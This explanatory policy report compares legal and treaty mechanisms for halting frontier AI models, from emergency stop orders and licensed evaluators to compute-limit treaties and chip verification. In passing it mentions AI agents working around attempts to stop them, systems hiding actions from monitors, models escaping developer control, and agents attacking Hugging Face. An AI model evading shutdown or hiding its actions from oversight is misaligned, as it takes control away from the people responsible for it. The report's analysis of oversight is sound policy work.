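- **An emergency stop order** lets officials halt a model themselves, with any review by a judge coming later.
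- **A data-centre moratorium** stops construction of the buildings where companies train and run models.

### Blocking a safe model or passing a dangerous one

An authority that decides whether a model may go ahead can mistakenly block a safe one, depriving the developer of sales and everyone else of any benefits, or approve a dangerous one, which may harm people who had no part in the decision. The burden of proof affects which mistake is more common, because it determines whether the model is allowed when the evidence is unclear.

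Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous, and testing gives these illustrative results:

| Test result | Safe models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 70 | 1 |
| Unclear | 18 | 5 |
| Alarming | 2 | 4 |

If the government has to prove danger, it can block only the models with alarming results, so it blocks two safe models and passes six dangerous ones. If developers have to prove safety, only the models with reassuring results pass, and the government blocks 20 safe models and passes one dangerous one. Moving the burden of proof to developers stops five more dangerous models but also blocks 18 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if passing a dangerous model does more than 18 ÷ 5 = 3.6 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

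Evidence about frontier models is often unclear. The Anthropic models that METR reviewed in October would probably pass if the government had to prove danger, and fail if Anthropic had to prove safety.

If passing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, an authority should block any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Civil courts usually rule for the side that is more likely to be right, but that standard suits disputes in which a mistake either way is equally bad. Better tests lead authorities to pass fewer dangerous models and block fewer safe ones, because fewer results are unclear. An unnecessary block does less harm if it is short rather than permanent.

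### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 rely mainly on disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York's general deadline is 72 hours.

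Under these laws, the company decides whether its model is safe enough to release. California's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but has to prove the company broke the law. The state can't block a model merely because it is dangerous. Perez found that state AI statutes create duties to report, assess or disclose, but no power to halt a system in operation.

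Anthropic supported all three laws. Amodei feared that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would create pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better-targeted laws later. It also costs little and never keeps a safe model off the market, but it stops a dangerous model only if the company, its customers or a legislature acts on the information. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough to justify binding rules.

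### Tests before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up voluntary testing of companies' AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones qualify for a government review of up to 30 days. The order gives companies no right to challenge these decisions in court.

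It also states that the section on testing does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives officials no new power to impose such requirements, but does not forbid them to use their existing powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

Amodei's proposal that month was much stricter. He based it on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. A qualified outsider would test every AI model above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse the release of one that posed unacceptable risks. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

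An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design meets the FAA's standards. The system can still fail if the agency depends too much on the company. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA then grounded them for 20 months. An AI agency would have a further problem, since engineers know far more about what makes an aircraft safe than anyone knows about what makes a frontier model safe. Approval based on weak tests could give the public false confidence.

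The main AI safety bill before the U.S. Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would require outside assessment of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department and give it unredacted records. The evaluator would report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months, covering internal use as well as public releases.

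The FRONTIER Act would have evaluators judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, rather than require approval for each new model. A sufficiently useful model could therefore pass despite considerable danger. Evaluators who disagreed about how much good AI will do could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

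Developers would choose and pay their evaluators, which could bias the evaluators in their favour. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring evaluators to be independent of the industry. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But evaluators would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

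Others object that such rules protect large companies from competition. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner calls Anthropic's proposals a barrier to entry and quotes David Sacks's accusation that the company is pursuing "regulatory capture". Much of this objection does not apply to the FRONTIER Act, because its financial thresholds are high enough that a start-up would not need a licensed evaluator. The start-up would still have to publish a report on any frontier model it released.

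A more serious weakness is that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not fix this gap themselves.

### Blocking a model through a court

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. No other agency or official could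 suspend a model.

According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Both the burden of proof and the instructions to the judge would therefore favour letting a dangerous model through.

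The draft was also weaker than Amodei's June proposal because it let evaluators certify themselves without meeting any government standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved after the June directive and the unlawful sanctions that preceded it. A court hearing makes it harder for officials to punish a critic or favour a rival. But a hearing may be too slow, since the main phase of the attack on Hugging Face lasted six days and a court might need longer than that just to understand the evidence. Judges can issue temporary orders quickly, but the department would first have to prepare a detailed case.

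Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said its draft bill did not contain everything the company wanted Congress to pass (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay, were too new to have become legislation. In November Amodei again proposed licensed testers and giving the government power to block models.

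In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when a dispute with Anthropic over the same issue put it on hold, according to Punchbowl's sources, as relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, but it did not oppose every part of the regulation and wanted companies to disclose risks publicly.

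### Emergency stop orders

The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion as Anthropic's draft, and also requires the risk to be imminent. The main difference is that the commerce secretary could act first and face a judge later. An order could halt training, release or internal use, and would proceed in two stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
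2. The secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires written findings and lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires new findings based on the current facts.

A company could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order. The department would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, and would bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But the secretary, or an officer the secretary chose, would judge the department's own decision. No court could review the order until it became final, unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A judge could then overturn the final order if it was unlawful or unreasonable, but would not decide the technical questions from scratch.

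The government could therefore impose a provisional order for 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 withdrawal, and lift it before any court could examine the evidence. This is a deliberate choice to accept more wrongful blocks so that fewer dangerous models get through. The time limits reduce the harm from mistakes.

The bill has several protections against political misuse. Every order would have to specify how the company could get it lifted. The secretary would have to publish final orders and send all orders to Congress within three days. These rules address objections such as the Cato Institute's complaint that the June action shut down major models "without any public explanation". But the secretary is a political appointee and could overrule the department's AI security chief. Orders could also apply to particular "categories of persons", which might allow another restriction based on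 nationality.

Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by following the bill's procedures. But this might not prevent a repeat of the June directive, for which the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence. Officials could avoid the procedures by citing a reason other than catastrophic risk.

Democrat Ted Lieu introduced another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, on 23 July 2026. It would require companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from an AI system to be able to cut off users, stop the system from running and shut it down completely. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred.

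An incident could be 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or a system hiding its actions from a monitor. The bill sets a lower bar than the FRONTIER Act in that an incident need not have hurt anyone, but a higher one in that officials could not act on a forecast alone. Incidents during structured testing would not count. OpenAI might argue that this exclusion covers the attack on Hugging Face, though Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. The bill may also exclude models that companies use only internally, because it defines covered companies by the systems they make available to others.

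A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof or when an order expires, so an unnecessary shutdown could last much longer than under the FRONTIER Act.

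Lieu's bill would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. The FRONTIER Act's maximum for disobeying an order is $10 million a day. Disobeying an order for a year would cost up to $7.3 billion under Lieu's bill and $3.65 billion under the FRONTIER Act. The richest developers might be able to afford either amount. The FRONTIER Act would also allow prison sentences of up to 10 years for wilful violations, which could punish executives rather than shareholders.

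### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

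Developers do not need the European Commission's approval before release. The Commission has to justify any intervention, and companies can challenge it in the EU's courts. The Commission can also accept binding promises from a developer instead of imposing a measure. This may solve problems faster than a lawsuit, but it gives large companies a chance to negotiate lenient terms. The Commission also cannot easily stop a company from training a model in California, because its strongest power is over access to the European market.

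| Law or proposal | Who decides | What could justify a restriction | Who must prove the case | Review | How a restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | The developer | No general power to restrict | The state, if it alleges a violation | Courts | – |
| Executive Order 14,409 | The developer, by volunteering | Nothing; testing is voluntary | Nobody | None created | Government access lasts up to 30 days before partners get the model |
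| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of the rules or systemic risk | The Commission | EU courts | When the Commission lifts it or a court annuls it |
| Anthropic's October draft | Federal court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department | The court decides from the start | On the court's terms |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department | Internal hearing, then a court | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods |
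| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An incident that has occurred | Not specified | Secretary, then an appeals court | No expiry date |

### What a stopping power needs

Having a legal power to stop a model does not guarantee that anyone will use it in time, or that it will work. Perez divides a stopping power into four elements:

- **Technical affordances** are the ways in which someone can physically stop the system, how quickly they work and what damage they might do.
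- **Interruption authority** is the right to stop it, including the conditions and any procedure for objecting.
- **Epistemic triggers** are the evidence that justifies a stop.
- **Epistemic standing** determines whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence.

Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, and the danger is usually obvious. Yet when a man became trapped in an escalator near Boston in February 2026, people walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing it. He died ten days later. A sudden stop at a chemical plant can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained staff must shut down equipment in a set order. Stopping one train affects others on the line.

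AI agents combine these difficulties, and they can also work around attempts to stop them. One company may supply an agent's model, another its computers and a third its tools, so stopping the agent at one point may leave it running elsewhere. In July, Hugging Face could block the attack on its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

Perez also studied about 1,400 reports of harm from the public AI Incident Database. Two language models from different companies independently classified each report under a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, people mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene in cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving robots, vehicles and agents.

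These figures don't show that a kill switch would have prevented 80% of AI accidents, because some harms, such as a single defamatory answer, are over before anyone can react. The database includes only incidents that people noticed and reported, so it isn't a random sample, and reports may omit stops that did happen. The two language models could also make the same mistakes, particularly when judging whether a stop had been possible. The difference between kinds of harm is probably more useful than the overall percentage, because it suggests that a new legal power would do little about robots and agents unless companies also had to build reliable ways to stop them.

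Systems with more autonomy were more likely to be stopped. This may be because an autonomous system keeps running long enough for someone to intervene, whereas a fake image has done much of its damage once people have seen it. This is not strong evidence that more capable agents will be easy to stop, since most of the systems in the database could not resist being stopped.

Perez then examined 40 laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could run again. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and that organisations using such a system suspend it if they have reason to think it dangerous.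 But Perez finds it unclear who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when use may resume.

The number of documents is a poor measure of their importance, since one European law can matter more than a dozen voluntary standards. But Perez's criteria do help identify what each American bill could borrow from the other. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve a model's weights and activity records after an order, but has no rules for restarting the model. The FRONTIER Act has detailed rules for lifting an order, but its emergency provisions do not require the company to preserve evidence.

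Perez's own proposal would require ways to stop an agent at several points and give a public authority emergency power over the computing infrastructure that agents run on. Regulators and evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need. The proposal also includes backup systems and plans to contain the damage, because any attempt to stop an agent might fail. Backups also matter when officials wrongly shut down a model, since a hospital that relies on it needs something else to use.

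### Moratoria on data centres

Under a data-centre moratorium, a legislature, local council or electricity regulator stops approving new sites for a set time or until it adopts new rules. No one has to judge a particular AI model. The evidence usually concerns electricity, water or noise, and a company cannot get an exemption by proving its AI is safe. Courts can review whether the authority had the power to impose the halt, but would rarely consider AI risk.

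The idea has support from opposite ends of American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, called for a national moratorium in December 2025. Nancy Mace, a Republican, proposed a construction freeze in South Carolina while running for governor, according to the Washington Examiner.

A moratorium on new data centres is simple to enforce because large buildings are easy to see. But it blocks computing capacity for hospitals and banks as well as for frontier training, and existing sites can still train dangerous models. It also helps companies that already own data centres, because start-ups would have to rent increasingly scarce capacity.

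Construction can also move elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 to limit their use of electricity and land, and accepted applications again in 2022 under stricter efficiency rules. Meanwhile, developers built many data centres across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. A halt in one American state would probably do even less to slow AI, since companies could build in another state without leaving the country.

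### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can replace state laws with a national rule, which is known as preemption. Supporters argue that a model sold nationwide should not have to meet 50 different sets of requirements. Small companies, unlike large ones, may not be able to afford lawyers in every state. California could also end up setting rules for people who cannot vote there. Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not, and that different laws let legislators see which ones work.

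The Trump administration favours broad federal preemption of state AI laws. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes a White House framework from March that would override those laws and leave "light-touch" oversight to existing agencies. An earlier executive order directed officials to identify state laws to oppose, and Axios expected California's and New York's frontier safety laws to be among the first targets. The president cannot repeal a state law by himself, so the administration needs Congress or a court to act.

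Both parties are divided. Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed Obernolte and Trahan's first draft within hours of its publication in June, though several Democrats supported it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

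The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws such as consumer protection laws. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive federal safety reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. This would keep some of the benefit of having several enforcers, even if the federal government lost interest.

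Anthropic's draft would override state laws on the same three subjects. According to Hashim, it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Preempting state laws is riskier when officials cannot update the federal rules that replace them. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The FRONTIER Act would let officials update their requirements for evaluators and safety plans, which makes the loss of state laws easier to justify.

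The bill's timing is harder to defend, because the ban on state rules would take effect immediately while companies would have a year to publish their federal safety plans. The largest developers would not have to hire an evaluator until a year after the department licensed the first one. If writing the licensing rules took the full 180 days allowed, outside assessments might not begin until at least 18 months after the bill became law. Congress could close that gap by keeping each state requirement in force until the federal one replacing it takes effect.

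## International agreements and how they could be checked

If the United States blocked a training run, a company in another country could still carry out a similar one, so people who want a long pause generally want a treaty. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It adds exact limits, inspectors and penalties to the prohibition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and suggest building up to it in stages.

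### How the draft treaty would work

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. The two would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body under it would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Scher and colleagues think that an American halt might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries alone might last a couple of years before someone else did. Other countries would therefore have to join. Their main incentive would be that members could buy and use AI chips under supervision but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders.

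Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. It already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it could accept AI inspections without joining an AI treaty.

The treaty would limit training by the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
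| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of PauseAI's and slightly below the about 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Companies could keep running their existing models. The treaty could not recall the many models that people have already downloaded, but it could prevent large modifications to them. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Anyone who broke the limits would count as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended.

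To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips. The draft would give each member 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Each member would also give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips, and a small firm could still use its relocated cluster remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

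Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Inspectors could also make up to 20 challenge inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.

Those visits have a serious weakness, because the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft bases the visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. A veto would at least make the other country wary, and both countries would continue to gather their own intelligence.

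The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise produce stronger models within the same limits. The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research in these areas, though work on narrow uses such as drug discovery could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier work. They are less confident about detecting small projects that use different methods. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would also face constitutional objections to prior restraint.

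A member suspected of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order more monitoring, demand that the member give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions" against any country, including one that never signed. These could include sabotaging systems by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to publicly explain its choice of target and state what would make it stop. The other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

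Scher and colleagues argue that this threat is essential to deterrence and that spelling it out would help prevent misuse. But a country outside the treaty would not have consented to it, and lawyers disagree about whether self-defence covers an attack on something that might become dangerous later. A strike based on poor intelligence could also start a war over a harmless data centre.

The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, wording common in arms control treaties. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still take protective actions against it after it left.

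### What it would cost

Scher and colleagues list five drawbacks of their proposal. The world would go without useful AI capabilities, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its lead in AI. Inspections might expose secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also misuse the powers to monitor computers and track researchers.

On the last point, they reply that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good answer to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts it is coming would see the surveillance as a certain harm, accepted to protect against a speculative danger.

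They also accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want a longer halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and because governments would need time to deal with unemployment and concentrated power even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

A much simpler treaty would limit the electricity supply of new data centres. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, proposes that the United States and China cap how many gigawatts they add. Satellites can detect sites of that size and the heat they give off, so the limit would be relatively easy to check. But it would not restrict what existing data centres train. It would also loosen over time as chips improve. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, replacing the old ones would double a site's computing power without using more electricity.

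### What inspectors could learn

Inspectors might need to locate AI chips, verify that those chips are not training a large model, or confirm that the model they are testing is the one the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assess methods for all three. They find that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. However, greater access also lets a rival learn more.

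| Method | What it can show | What a rival could learn | Readiness, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction of large data centres, but probably not whether they are for AI | Little that it could not already see | Available |
| Chip register and physical counts | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Location and size of each site | Under a year |
| Monitoring of entrances | Whether chips enter or leave | Movements of equipment | Under two years |
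| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Possibly only a general location | Two to four years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That a group cannot usefully join a large training run | Network layout, but no code | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating part of a declared job | Whether the chips did what the owner reported | Code and weights, if security fails | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
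| Secure processor beside each chip | What work the chip does, or how much | Only the agreed answers, if security holds | Up to two years to design and test, then time to install |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret research, training or sites | Whatever the person knows | Available |

Limiting the connections between chips is one of the most promising methods. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions in text needs far less communication. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. They could check this by examining cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. However, slow connections would also hamper some permitted work, such as generating video, and new training methods might need less communication.

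Rerunning part of a job would give inspectors much stronger evidence. The owner would keep a record of everything its chips did, and inspectors would rerun part of a recorded job in a trusted data centre to see whether the results matched. Ideally, the data centre would report only whether they matched. But the owner would have to send its code there, and a government might guard that code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

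A secure processor could be used to answer the same question without code leaving the building. It would sit with the AI chip in a sealed case that would disable the chip if anyone tampered with the case. Each government would have to be sure the other had not built in a secret way to control or read the device.

Some Nvidia chips could let an inspector test a rival's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test to the developer. These chips have a protected area that runs only software both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against the best-resourced intelligence agencies. Even a perfectly secure test could miss abilities that its questions don't cover.

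Al Ramiah and colleagues divide the tools into three "intervention points". Technical controls, such as regular licence renewals for chips, could restrict or record what the chips do, but most are not ready. Traceability, through registers and identity checks on buyers, shows who has the chips but not what they are doing with them. Regulation, such as export controls and production quotas, detects nothing by itself, but it can reduce the number of sites inspectors have to visit. Export controls already exist, though not under a shared treaty. The paper takes most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so it is not independent evidence that the methods would work.

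The estimates in the table date from November 2024. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on controls built into chips, and thought the most relevant estimate was that the controls would take two to five more years. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend mainly on people visiting data centres. Governments know how to organise such visits but may find them hard to accept.

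### Why a compute limit ages

A fixed compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a limit that starts at *C* must fall to *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years to hold capability constant.

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that *g*, the factor by which efficiency improves each year, is about 3. If efficiency instead improves sixfold a year, the limit must fall 36-fold in two years, from 10²⁴ operations to about 2.8 × 10²².

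| Years after signing | Limit if efficiency triples yearly | Limit if it improves sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

At the faster rate, within three years the prohibition would cover training runs too small to require even a report under the original draft. The size at which owners must declare a cluster would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to less than two after two years at the slower rate, or less than half of one at the faster rate. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They propose restricting research mainly for this reason, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

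Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the arithmetic needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the slower rate. A jump like that could make a limit obsolete before officials noticed.

The limit may take longer to become outdated than the table suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a method makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient. A yearly rate measured on frontier models could therefore overstate progress in runs small enough to fall under a low limit. But researchers confined to small runs would have more reason to look for methods that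 work at that scale.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power used, and that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms. According to backslashN, Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

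Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators use a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is still a hundred times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 2.6 years. If it improved threefold a year, that would take about 4.2 years. Models that took considerably less than 10²⁶ operations could be matched within the limit sooner. One commenter replying to backslashN concluded that secret projects are easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Another guessed that Anthropic's strongest model had needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If so, even after a threefold improvement,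 training an equivalent model would still take 10²⁶.

Officials could keep revising the limit, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad capability tests to decide by how much. If a new model matched an older one with a third of the operations, for example, they would lower the limit accordingly. Under the draft treaty, the technical body's director could lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

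Another option is to limit a more direct measure of capability. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would not weaken as algorithms improved, because loss measures a model's prediction error rather than the computation used to train it. Kaplan welcomed the idea, although such a limit would still miss any capabilities added by post-training.

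### Who decides that it is safe to resume

Finke examined eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specified what achievement would end the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early. An AI treaty would need to specify this, since most of its supporters hope that development will eventually be safe enough to resume.

Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the limits: alignment researchers with a record of solving problems over many years, an established consensus that their methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single closely monitored project to continue development. But the Executive Council would decide, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place even after everyone else considered them unnecessary.

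Under Finke's plan, the restrictions would expire unless governments agreed to keep them. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for resuming. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. This favours whichever country is most eager to resume, since it only has to refuse an extension.

He would not let a council of experts make the decision alone, because governments may weigh risks differently. One might worry mainly about unemployment and another about AI escaping control. A council could instead judge a narrower question, such as whether a capable model can resist attempts to make it produce harmful output.

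It is hard to judge even whether a safety condition has been met. In one safety test Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model, and none of them succeeded on all ten tasks. When a similar challenge was open to anyone, several people did so within five days. A condition based on the first result would have been met too early. Progress in safety research is harder to verify than a fixed date, but it is a better guide because a date is almost no evidence of safety.

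Lifting the limits would also change who leads. Suppose one country can devote 10²⁵ operations a day to a training run and its rival 10²⁴. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations per run, the first finishes the largest permitted run in 2.4 hours and the second in a day, so the difference hardly matters. If the limit suddenly rose to 10²⁶, the first would finish in 10 days and the second in 100. The country with fewer chips would therefore have reason to oppose lifting the limit, no matter how safe development had become.

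Raising the limit gradually would make each gap smaller. At a limit of 3 × 10²⁴, for example, the two countries would finish less than three days apart. The draft treaty also lets the Executive Council limit chip production, which could stop either country from stockpiling chips for when the restrictions end. Neither measure would preserve today's American lead, and Chinese negotiators would probably not want a measure that did.

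The rules for leaving early involve a similar trade-off, because stricter terms make leaving less dangerous for the other members but joining less attractive. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct, so that members could respond if an outsider started catching up. The 12 months in the draft treaty would give other members longer to react, and a departing country would have to leave its large clusters behind.

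### What earlier restrictions suggest

| Precedent | What it restricted | Who decided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | Governments | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| START I, signed in 1991 | American and Soviet warheads, missiles and bombers | The two governments | Expired in 2009; its successor expired in 2026 |
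| Gene-splicing pause, 1974–75 | A few kinds of experiment | Leading biologists | A conference at Asilomar replaced it with safety conditions |
| US virus-research pause, 2014–17 | Federal funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The White House | The government replaced it with case-by-case review |

Nuclear arms control is the best evidence that rivals can inspect each other. Under START I, they carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with seals, sensors and about 1,400 cameras. Continuations describes an AI equivalent for each part of this system, with large data centres as the declared sites and chips as the material to count.

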